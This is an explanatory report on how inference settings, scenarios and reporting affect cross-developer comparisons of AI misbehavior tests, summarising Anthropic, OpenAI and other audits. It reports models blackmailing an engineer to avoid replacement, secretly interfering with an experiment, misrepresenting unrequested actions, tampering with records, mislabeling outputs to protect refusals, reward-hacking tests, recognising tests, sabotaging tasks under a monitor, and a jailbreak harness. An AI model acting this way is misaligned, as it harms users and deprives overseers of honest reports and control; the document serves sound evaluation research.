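In Anthropic's main audit, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user and simulated the environment, starting from 250 short scenario descriptions. The standard Claude Opus 4 then scored each conversation without seeing the tested model's name. Anthropic ran its own models with thinking off, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do not reason before answering either, but o3 and o4-mini reason at every turn.

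The audit's clearest finding about misuse comes from four models that all ran without reasoning, so thinking mode cannot explain the difference between them. With a system prompt that encouraged misuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with harmful projects such as developing spyware, usually after a simple request. Opus 4 gave some of the same help but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 rarely gave it. Bowman and colleagues also found the judge's scores more consistently reasonable for high-stakes misuse than for other behaviors.

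Their finding that o3 was often as well aligned as the Claude models, or better, is harder to interpret because o3 reasoned and Claude did not. Some of o3's advantage could come from that difference in settings, though turning thinking on might have either improved or worsened Claude's scores. On misuse, Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 even without thinking.

A second audit did not reproduce o3's advantage. Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times, mostly through many short conversations, and o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. The main audit used conversations of 32 or 80 turns, so the ranking may depend on conversation length. But the two audits also used different auditor models and instructions, which may explain the difference instead.

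OpenAI, by contrast, enabled reasoning for Claude in most of its tests. "Claude Opus 4" therefore usually refers to different configurations in the two reports. A reader who combined its misuse score from Anthropic with its jailbreak score from OpenAI would be mixing results obtained under different settings.

OpenAI's scheming tests included some runs with Claude's reasoning disabled. OpenAI designed the 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. In one scenario, an agent must promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool to get access to it, and then finds that using the tool would produce a much better outcome. The tests recorded whether the agent took a misaligned action and whether it lied about it afterward. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the 13 rates.

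Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. The weights and scenarios were the same, so this is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than any comparison between Opus 4 and o3. The test also used agents, which the Qwen3 studies did not test both with and without reasoning. However, a few scenarios can dominate the average. If Opus 4's rate rose from 0% to 65% in one scenario and stayed the same in the other twelve, its average would rise by 5 percentage points. OpenAI recognized this problem and also counted the scenarios in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% or below 50%.

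Comparisons between the developers are weaker. Across the 13 scenarios, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. But OpenAI had developed almost all the scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. These scenarios may be more likely to elicit failures from other OpenAI models than from Claude, so the companies' averages could be similar even if their models really differ.

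OpenAI also concluded that reasoning models tended to perform best across the exercise, and cited Anthropic's results as support. But o3 and o4-mini were the only models that reasoned in Anthropic's main audit, so its results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of OpenAI's other training. Bowman and colleagues also describe o4-mini inconsistently, grouping it with o3 as well aligned overall in their summary but calling it worse on many measures in their account of the main audit. OpenAI's own scheming results showed no consistent advantage for reasoning models.

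### Developer messages in the math-tutor test

OpenAI's Tutor jailbreak test shows how excluding a setting can make a comparison more equal but less realistic. The model had to act as a math tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer, while the simulated user tried to talk it into giving the full solution. The most effective attempt was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching.

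OpenAI put the tutoring instructions in a system message for every model. o3 and o4-mini did very well, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did less well. Sonnet 4 with reasoning disabled was also among the best, far ahead of Opus 4 with reasoning enabled. Because those two runs differed in both model and reasoning setting, the gap between them doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

OpenAI then added a developer message for its own models. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect score. OpenAI left these scores out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent role.

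This was reasonable for a test of how models respond to the same type of instruction. But an application builder can send GPT-4.1 a developer message, so the system-message score may underestimate how well that builder's tutor would resist students. A builder choosing between GPT-4.1 and Claude would need GPT-4.1's score with a developer message and Claude's with a system message. A researcher studying how the models handle a shared interface would need both models' system-message scores.

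Roles with the same name may also carry different authority across developers. Bowman and colleagues used the "system" role for OpenAI's models, some of which receive it as a developer message. This matters for the misuse results because the auditor often used that role to encourage harmful behavior.

Some score gaps in OpenAI's tests had causes other than inference settings. On StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreaks, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI attributed most of this difference to mistakes by its automated judge. The judge often misgraded answers that redirected the user instead of bluntly refusing, and it made this mistake more often with the Claude models.

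In another test, Claude did slightly better than o3 at following the system message when a user tried to override it. Human testers had written the user's messages while looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do well, and noted that Claude might have other weaknesses the test didn't cover.

### Tool formats and discarded reasoning

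Anthropic's auditing software put tool calls and their results in the text of the conversation, between special tags that the system prompt explained, instead of using the dedicated tool-call features in the developers' APIs. Anthropic had built this format for Claude but also used it to test OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues thought that outside developers often used similar methods, but acknowledged that the format put OpenAI's models in a harder and less familiar situation than the one they were intended for.

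GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Usually the model claimed to use a tool but ended its turn without calling it. The text format is a more likely cause for both models than the software's failure to preserve reasoning between turns. That failure can't explain GPT-4o's errors, because GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning.

If the errors affected only those transcripts, they could change a yes-or-no misbehavior rate by at most about 6 percentage points. The limit is higher for tests that depend on tools, where the errors were more common. A model might also behave differently in an unfamiliar format without making a visible error, and the 6-point limit does not account for this. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the errors did not substantially affect the results on misuse and sycophancy but did complicate those on deception and self-preservation. They did not report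 scores for strategic deception and self-preservation, partly because the auditor and judge also struggled with those scenarios.

Another Anthropic test, SHADE-Arena, used the APIs' own tool features but still discarded hidden reasoning between turns. An agent has to complete a harmless task and a secret harmful one while another model watches for suspicious actions. The Claude models succeeded at the harmful tasks much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how capable the models were under these conditions. Losing its earlier reasoning could make o3 worse at sabotage by making it worse at any long task.

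To account for this, they also divided the success rate on the harmful tasks by the success rate on the main tasks. In an invented example, one model completes 60% of the main tasks and 12% of the harmful ones, while another completes 30% and 6%. The first succeeds at the harmful tasks twice as often, but both have a ratio of 20%.

The ratio only partly corrects for the lost reasoning, which could hurt the secret task more than the main one because a model has to plan the secret task around the main one. After the adjustment, o3 was less effective at sabotage than expected and o4-mini was more effective than expected. Both models reason at every turn and both lost that reasoning, so the loss alone can't easily explain why their results deviated in opposite directions.

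OpenAI's factual-accuracy tests also disabled web browsing, a tool that people often use. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time and gave relatively few false answers, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but made more errors.

The results without web search show that the companies' models handled uncertainty differently, but not which models would mislead users more often in a product that has it. With browsing enabled, the models did so well that the questions were almost too easy to be useful. OpenAI suggested that its models may have struggled without browsing partly because it had trained them on the assumption that they could browse.

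### Blackmail rates from a modified scenario

Anthropic's blackmail scenario produced some of the best-known misbehavior rates. In the scenario, a model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it can threaten to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported the rates for five models in the standard scenario. Bowman and colleagues later gave rates for o3 and o4-mini, but had to modify the scenario to test these two models.

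| Model | Scenario | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Standard | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | Standard | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Standard | 79% |
| o3 | Modified | 9% |
| o4-mini | Modified | 1% |

The modification may have changed how often any model would blackmail, but putting these rates in one ranking would make o3 look about ten times less likely to blackmail than Opus 4.

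The 87-point gap is the sum of the difference between Opus 4 and o3 in the modified scenario and the effect of the modification on Opus 4. The difference between the models would account for 81 of the 87 points if Opus 4 blackmailed in 90% of modified runs, but only 11 if it did so in 20%. Both rates are invented, and finding the real one would require running Opus 4 in the modified scenario.

The rates for o3 and o4-mini can be compared with each other because both come from the modified scenario, but blackmail rates don't capture other misbehavior. Bowman and colleagues found that models that did not blackmail often took other misaligned actions, and that o3 sometimes made up facts that served its own interests. They also built the scenarios around known problems in Claude. They therefore recommend treating the results as evidence that each model will sometimes behave this way, not as a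 measure of which model is more misaligned.

Low rates in such an artificial scenario can also be misleading if a model recognizes the test. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed in the original scenario, but did so in about 7% of runs when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Outside testers cannot do this through an API, because it requires changing the model's internal activity while it runs. Some of the difference between two developers' low rates could therefore come from how easily their models recognize a test.

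### Petri 2.0 and the missing settings

Anthropic reduced one source of bias in Petri 2.0 by using models from several developers to run and score the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each acted as the auditor in all 181 scenarios, which gave 362 conversations per tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every conversation, so each tested model received 1,086 scores. These are less informative than scores from 1,086 separate conversations would be, because each set of three describes the same conversation.

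Petri 2.0 tested every model with its default sampling settings. Anthropic turned thinking off by default for its own models and OpenAI's, hoping to see more varied behavior. Its post does not state whether Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro ran with thinking on. In the specification-gaming tests, Grok 4 had no setting to control its reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro ran only with reasoning set to "low" or "high". Both probably reasoned in Petri 2.0 too, while the Claude and GPT models did not.

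The comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 is therefore easier to interpret than the others. The two models performed about equally well and had the best results overall, which is useful evidence that neither was clearly safer in these scenarios with thinking off. They could still differ with thinking on, which is how many customers use them.

Grok 4 deceived simulated users more than the other models did. Anthropic read the conversations and found that Grok 4 often took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when the user asked. The Claude and GPT models were not reasoning, and they might have acted or explained themselves differently if they had been, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from Grok 4 itself.

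Statements about possibly being in a test were more frequent in Gemini 3 Pro's output than in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but much less frequent than in the output of recent Claude models. Anthropic describes such statements as appearing in a model's reasoning, so their rate could depend on whether a model reasons and how much of its reasoning the judges can read.

Anthropic had also made the scenarios more realistic for version 2.0, partly by having a classifier reject implausible messages from the auditor. It tested the changes on ten models. The Claude models stated that they were being tested less often, with a median relative drop of 47.3%. The changes also reduced how often several models took actions nobody had requested. One likely reason is that some models missed opportunities to misbehave that had become less obvious. A model could therefore look better on Petri 2.0 than on the earlier version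 even if its weights and settings stayed the same.

Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios, and treats them mainly as relative measures. Comparing two models within one version of Petri partly avoids this problem, but the gap between the models can also change if a new version includes more scenarios about a behavior that one of them is prone to.

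### A token limit that changed a ranking

An experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows how an inference setting can change the ranking of one developer's models. They asked models to judge 18 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a mass surveillance system. The judge had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always that it had not.

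The prompt also included a statement that the developer would use conversations labeled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behavior in future models. Many Claude judges then gave the wrong label, apparently to protect the refusals. Opus 4.8 did so in 50.0% of calls with a budget of 10,000 tokens and in 74.4% with 32,000 tokens.

At 10,000 tokens, some calls ended before Opus 4.8 had given any label, and these counted toward the total but not as wrong labels. The larger budget may therefore have raised the measured rate of mislabeling without making the model more willing to mislabel. The difference could arise if Opus 4.8 mislabeled at the same underlying rate with both budgets but ran out of tokens in about a third of the calls with the smaller one.

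Lynch and colleagues reported the higher figure. Claude Opus 4.6 mislabeled 62.2% of calls, so Opus 4.8 would have looked like the better judge with the smaller budget and the worse one with the larger. The three other Claude models tested mislabeled 82.2% to 85.6%. In the reported results, every Claude model gave a correctly formatted label in at least 88.9% of calls, so missing labels could add at most about 11 percentage points to any of these rates.

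Models from other developers mislabeled much less often, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Missing labels are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The selection of conversations might, because in all of them Claude refused for reasons that other Claude models may be especially inclined to defend. Lynch and colleagues did not search equally for refusals that would matter more to GPT or Gemini, so they advise against treating the rates as a general ranking of judges.

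Changing the instructions had an even larger effect than changing the token budget. When the prompt defined any refusal as non-compliant, even an ethical one, Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. But 75.6% of its responses then contained no valid label, so it was still not a reliable judge. Most such responses in this experiment were deliberate refusals to label, which Lynch and colleagues consider acceptable. A table that reported only wrong labels would not show this change from mislabeling to refusing.

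The conclusion about motive is more reliable than the comparison between developers. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the prompt, so that the developer would discourage behavior labeled "compliant", the share of calls Opus 4.8 mislabeled fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Only the stated consequence changed, while the model, conversations and correct answers stayed the same. The drop therefore shows that the consequence affected Opus 4.8's labels, whatever rate another developer's model would have had.

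### Scenarios built around particular models

The longer agent tests by Lynch and colleagues are harder to compare across developers. In one test, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in 8 more. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

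Random variation is unlikely to explain Gemini's result. Its 11 cases in 20 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%, compared with 0% to 16% for a model with no cases in 20 runs. But the researchers had refined this scenario mainly by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might interfere secretly just as often if the scenario were refined around its own weaknesses.

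Their post also doesn't report the thinking mode, reasoning effort or temperature for these runs. If they left effort at the provider defaults, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at high effort and GPT-5.5 at medium. Readers could not then tell from the published rates whether GPT-5.5 would interfere more often at high effort, or Gemini less often at medium.

The ranking also changed with the type of misbehavior. In a second scenario, a company founder asks an agent to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. Grok 4.3 tampered with company records in 19 of 20 runs, although it had interfered with the AI experiment in only 3 of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the records but had openly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered in 6 runs, fewer than GPT-5.5's 13. Developing a scenario around a model did not guarantee a high rate. Much of the work on the fraud scenario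 used Claude Opus 4.5, which tampered in only 2 runs.

In a third scenario, an agent discovers that its company has published a misleading safety claim. The researchers used prompts specific to each AI company where they had them, so the models did not all receive the same text. They counted how often the agent itself leaked confidential information. Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often, in 3 of 20 runs, while six models did so once and six never did. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

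Opus 4.5 was one of the six models that never leaked in the final version of the test, but it had leaked more often in earlier versions where a human colleague played a more active part. Its final rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with a more persistent colleague. Lynch and colleagues treat these counts as evidence that particular failures recur, not as a way to rank the models. The conclusion that Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret interference recurs does not depend on how any other model was set up.

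## Standardizing a comparison without access to the weights

Lynch and colleagues did not need to match Gemini 3.1 Pro's settings to any other model's to show that it secretly interferes with experiments. Testers do need matched settings to claim that one developer's model misbehaves less than another's, and the right way to match them depends on what the testers want to know. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients would not fix the comparison, because the two figures measure different things.

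### What the comparison is for

If a customer wants to know how each model behaves as shipped, the tester should keep the provider's default settings and filters, and test the app itself if the customer will use an app. A researcher who wants to know how the models behave under equal conditions needs settings available on all of them. A security team that wants to find the worst behavior each model shows within the settings its provider permits needs to search those settings, with the same number of tries for every model.

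OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly separates tests of what a model can do at its best, tests of how well safeguards resist attack, and comparisons of models under equivalent conditions. For comparisons, OpenAI recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budgets, with either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses fixed in advance. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, so the advice may not transfer fully to misbehavior rates.

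A search for the worst behavior has to include more than temperature and effort. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts used Codex to build a harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The harness inserted the same bypass pattern throughout the conversation and obtained prohibited cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who varied only the API's settings would have measured resistance to a much weaker attacker.

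Such a search also puts models with many settings at a disadvantage. Suppose two models misbehave 5% of the time at every setting, and the tester sends 100 prompts at each. By chance alone, the highest observed rate averages about 7% for a model with three settings and about 9% for a model with twelve. Testers can avoid this bias by finding the worst setting with one group of prompts and measuring its rate with another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends the same separation when evaluators tune a capability test, and suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the reported result.

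### Six ways to match two models

| Matching rule | What it makes equal | What it leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Provider defaults | What the caller specifies, which is nothing | Effort, thinking mode, sampling and hidden instructions |
| Same named level | The word in the request | The amount of reasoning that the word produces |
| Same token use | The average amount of text each model writes | Price, and how much each model achieves per token |
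| Same cost | The amount spent | The number of tokens, which also changes whenever a price does |
| Same task performance | Ability on a chosen set of tasks | Effort, tokens and cost |
| Each developer's recommended setup | Each developer's approval of the conditions | Potentially every setting, including safety instructions |

Testing models at their providers' default settings is suitable for studying how they behave for customers who change nothing. It is less suitable for comparing models under equal conditions, because Claude Opus 5 would run at high effort and GPT-6.1 Sol at medium. Setting both to "high" would not make the conditions equal, because only the name of the setting would match.

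To match models on token use, a tester should first measure each model's average at each effort setting, using harmless tasks separate from the misbehavior test. Suppose model A averages 2,000 tokens at low effort, 6,000 at medium and 15,000 at high, while model B averages 5,500, 12,000 and 30,000. The closest match is A at medium and B at low. Measuring on the misbehavior test's own prompts could make the chosen settings depend on how often each model refuses, because a refusal may take 50 tokens and a harmful answer 2,000.

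Testers who give each model the same number of tokens also have to choose that number. In UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A comparison at 10 million tokens might therefore not hold at 100 million. Testers can check this by comparing the models at two or more matched budgets.

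Matching by cost is most useful for attackers and buyers with a fixed budget. If one try costs $c$ and produces a harmful answer with probability $q$, the expected cost per harmful answer is $c/q$. A model that costs $0.02 per try and gives a harmful answer 1% of the time produces one for every $2 spent, on average. A second model that costs $0.20 per try and gives a harmful answer 4% of the time produces one for every $5. The first model is cheaper to misuse even though its misbehavior rate is lower. A price cut on the second model could reverse that order without any change in either model's behavior.

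Matching by task performance helps when a judge counts only completed acts, because a more capable agent can complete more of the harmful acts it attempts. The tester adjusts each model's effort setting until both solve, say, 60% of a set of ordinary tasks, then compares their misbehavior at those settings. Sometimes no match exists, because the weaker model at maximum effort still solves fewer tasks than the stronger model at minimum effort.

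Cheating can also distort the match. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that exploited flaws in the tests. A tester who matched models on the uncorrected figure would have paired GPT-5.4 with a more capable model because of the misbehavior under study.

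OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex, since customers are likely to use it. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. In such a comparison, Codex would be a recommended setup for GPT models but an unfamiliar one for Claude.

A general comparison of misbehavior needs more than one rule. Using provider defaults and matching token use would be a sensible minimum, because defaults reflect what customers get and matching token use removes one large difference between models. Agent tests should also match task performance if the judge counts completed acts.

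### Crossed designs

A tester can avoid relying on one matching rule by running every model at every setting it supports, which statisticians call a crossed design. The table shows hypothetical misbehavior rates for three models under two system-prompt conditions and two effort levels.

| Setting | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty system prompt, low effort | 3% | 10% | 12% |
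| Empty system prompt, high effort | 5% | 12% | 9% |
| Shared system prompt, low effort | 6% | 13% | 11% |
| Shared system prompt, high effort | 8% | 15% | 6% |

Model A ranges from 3% to 8%, B from 10% to 15% and C from 6% to 12%. A's highest rate is below B's lowest, so A would still rank below B if the two models' settings didn't match. C has the highest rate of the three in the first row and the lowest in the last, so the tester can't rank it against either A or B.

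Models can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. If C's rate had been one point above A's in every row, their ranges would still overlap, but A would rank below C throughout. Testers should therefore compare models row by row and use the ranges as a stricter second check.

Both checks need enough responses. With 500 independent responses per cell, A's 7-point advantage over B in the last row is about 3.5 standard errors, which chance is unlikely to explain. The 2-point gap between A's highest rate and B's lowest is only about one standard error. The tester could claim that A misbehaves less than B at matching settings, but not yet that A's highest rate is below B's lowest. C's 2-point reversals are just as uncertain. For a 2-point gap to be twice its standard error, the tester would need about 2,000 responses per cell.

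A statistical model can use all the cells at once. If $p$ is the chance that model $m$ misbehaves on prompt $i$ under setting $s$, one option is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms} + u_i$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of misbehavior. On the right, $\mu$ is a baseline, $a_m$ is the effect of the model, $b_s$ is the average effect of the setting, and $u_i$ allows some prompts to provoke more misbehavior than others. The term $c_{ms}$ measures how differently the setting affects that particular model. If it is close to zero for every model and setting, changing the settings does not change the ranking. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used statistical models of this broad type to analyze 22 language models it accessed through APIs. This approach quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do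 not use regression, and it separated different sources of variation. NIST analyzed accuracy on three benchmarks, so applying the approach to misbehavior is an extension.

Crossed designs, which test every combination of settings, quickly become expensive. Three effort levels, two system prompts, two temperatures and two harnesses make 24 cells, and testing six models with 500 responses per cell would require 72,000 responses. Changing one setting at a time from a common starting point would require only 6 cells, but it would miss cases where two settings matter only in combination. Broad designs are still possible outside the large AI companies. Princeton researchers completed more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models for their study of agent reliability, according to their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

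### Missing cells

Some cells will be empty because a model doesn't offer the setting. Suppose the tester adds a row with thinking off, which A allows and B does not, and A misbehaves 45% of the time there. A's average over its five cells is now 13.4%, while B's average over its four is 12.5%. A looks worse on average, although it misbehaves less often than B at every setting they share.

The tester should leave the missing cell blank, rank the models only on shared cells, and report A's extra result separately. Filling the blank with an estimate is risky because thinking can affect models in opposite directions. The equation above could produce an estimate only by assuming something about $c_{ms}$ for a setting where nobody can run the model.

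The meaning of the 45% depends on the question. For a comparison under equal conditions, it is extra information about A. For the worst behavior within permitted settings, it determines the result, because an attacker can turn off thinking in A but not in B. For behavior as shipped, it matters only if A runs without thinking by default or if many customers run it that way.

### A minimum record for each run

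Readers can only check any of this if the tester records what happened in each run.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The model requested, and the model that the interface names in each response |
| Date | When the run started and ended |
| Endpoint and host | The company and interface that served the model, and the numerical precision if known |
| Prompts | The full text and role of every message, including tool definitions |
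| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k and seed, and whether the tester set each one, left it unset or could not change it |
| Thinking mode | On, off or adaptive, and whether the harness returned earlier reasoning |
| Effort | The level or token budget, even if it was the default |
| Tokens used | Reasoning and answer tokens for each response, where the provider reports them |
| Truncations | The output limit, and how many responses reached it or came back empty |
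| Harness version | The exact version of the code, and how it shortens long histories |
| Filters | Which were active, how many requests they blocked, and whether another model answered instead |

The judge's model, prompt and settings belong in the same file, along with the reason for each choice. A reader who knows only that the temperature was 1.0 can't tell whether the tester preferred that value or had no alternative.

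Software can do much of this work. Inspect, an evaluation framework from UK AISI, supports more than 20 model providers as well as models that testers run themselves, so one test can cover many developers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) classifies Inspect as a tool that logs each run's prompts, completions, scores and configuration. Those logs cover much of the table. But the logged configuration is what the tester requested, which may differ from what the host applied. If OpenRouter ignores a temperature of 0, the log will still contain 0. Hidden instructions can't appear in the log because they never pass through the tester's software.

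The International Network advises evaluators to save the model version, provider, exact code version, inference settings and prompt templates with the full logs. It also recommends labels that distinguish trial runs from the final test, because a later reader could otherwise mistake a debugging run with a 300-token limit for the reported result.

### What reporting standards ask for

Official guidance on these records is recent and mostly voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to the Princeton researchers, the draft focuses on capability but notes that many of its practices also apply to other model properties. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft also advises evaluators to give confidence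 intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims broader than the benchmark supports.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), offers advice for evaluators of all kinds. The table compares these documents with the International Network's guide, OpenAI's playbook and the minimum fields that Reuel and colleagues use to judge whether someone could repeat a test.

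| Guidance | What it asks testers to report | Does it cover misbehavior tests? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft | Protocol settings, uncertainty and qualified claims; testers should also consider item-level results and transcripts | Partly, since its focus is capability |
| International Network | Version, provider, code version, settings, prompts, scoring, safeguards and full logs | No, it leaves out propensity and safeguard tests |
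| ISED | Purpose, method, version, temperature, prompts, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Yes, in general terms |
| OpenAI | Claim, model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards, budget and checks on validity | It covers safeguards but leaves misalignment open |
| Reuel and colleagues | Temperature and output limit; for agents, also the harness, plan and limits | Yes, for any benchmark in their collection |

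The closest thing to a requirement is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the International Network points to. The code's safety chapter requires evaluators to show that others can reproduce their results and that the results are valid both within the test and beyond it. Arbitrary settings can undermine validity beyond the test because the results may not carry over to real use.

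The guidance has gaps for misbehavior tests. The minimum fields from Reuel and colleagues include the output limit but not how many responses it cut off, even though the same limit can affect two models very differently. ISED advises evaluators to share jailbreak methods that would help attackers only with trusted parties, such as the developer, so a public record may have to describe a harmful prompt instead of reproducing it. The settings are much less sensitive, and testers can usually publish them in full.

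Actual reporting falls far short of even the shortest list. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one minimum field. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the output limit from 95.6%. Both the developer and an outside party had published results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

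Part of the collection comes from automated copies of leaderboards, so some of these details may exist in papers or appendices, but a reader who sees only the leaderboard would still lack them. The omissions matter because organizations often get different scores. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organizations had measured the same thing, scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreement is probably chance, but nobody can tell how much without the settings.

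The Princeton researchers asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They run each task five times, which would also suit misbehavior tests.

### Detecting a change in a hosted model

Even a complete record describes a hosted model only on the dates of the run. Testers can check for later changes by resending the same prompts and comparing the outputs. Because outputs vary even when the model stays the same, testers need a statistical test to judge whether the differences reflect a real change.

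Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap test for APIs that return log probabilities. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its most likely next tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and repeats the request, for example ten times. On a later date, the tester does the same again. For each of the $n$ tokens that appear, let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ be the average log probabilities on the two dates. The test statistic is their average difference:

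$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 in June, then −0.58 and −1.04 in July. The differences are 0.08 and 0.16, so $S$ is 0.12. To find out whether that is unusual, the tester runs a permutation test by mixing the June and July responses, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating $S$. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed.

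Chauvin and colleagues tested it on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some had received extra training, and others had some of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
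|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of 50-token responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy, where the error ranges of the first two overlap. The log-probability test could detect a change to a model after a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had more trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model.

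The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the usual 5% threshold would raise a false alarm about once a day, so they flagged a change only when the statistic was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that average rate, an endpoint has roughly a 7% chance of changing during a month-long misbehavior test.

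Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host. Chauvin and colleagues found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints but found one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, so testers need to name the host even for a closed model. Nobody confirmed the changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

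Many models don't support this test. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers they monitored. Where only text is available, testers can use the method in *You've Changed* (2025). It collects large text samples from fixed prompts on different dates and compares them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method can also detect a change in how much of a mixed sample comes from each of two models, which could reveal a new routing rule.

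*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also works from returned answers and aims to reduce the cost. It assumes the user can set the temperature, which Claude Opus 5 and some other recent models no longer allow.

These methods detect a change but not its cause, since new weights, a new system prompt and different hardware can all trigger the log-probability test. A detected change also doesn't mean that misbehavior changed, because one step of fine-tuning may have no practical effect on refusals. Missing a change is more worrying for a safety test. For example, a provider could add a filter that acts only on requests about weapons, and the response to "x" would stay the same.

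Testers therefore need a second, fixed set of prompts that resembles the misbehavior test. This set requires far more responses. A tester would need about 1,050 independent responses on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% at the usual significance threshold. A practical compromise is to run the smaller test daily where the API allows it, and to send the larger set at the start and end of the study and whenever the smaller test suggests a change. Sending requests to all the models in random order over the same days also helps, because otherwise one model's results might all come from before a change and another's from after it.

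### What needs the developer's help

Without the developer's help, testers can choose the question, run the crossed design, keep the record and watch for changes. They depend on the developer for four other things.

A stable snapshot would let a second team repeat the test on the same model. Developers already name dated versions, but outsiders can't verify that everything behind the name stays fixed. A promise to announce changes to the weights or the serving software would be more useful than the name alone. Tests detected no change in 19 OpenAI endpoints, which suggests that this stability is achievable.

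Developers could also disclose the instructions they add to API requests. If they want to keep the wording secret, they could publish a version number and update it whenever the text changes. Testers would still not know whether the instructions discourage flattery, but they would know whether two runs used the same instructions.

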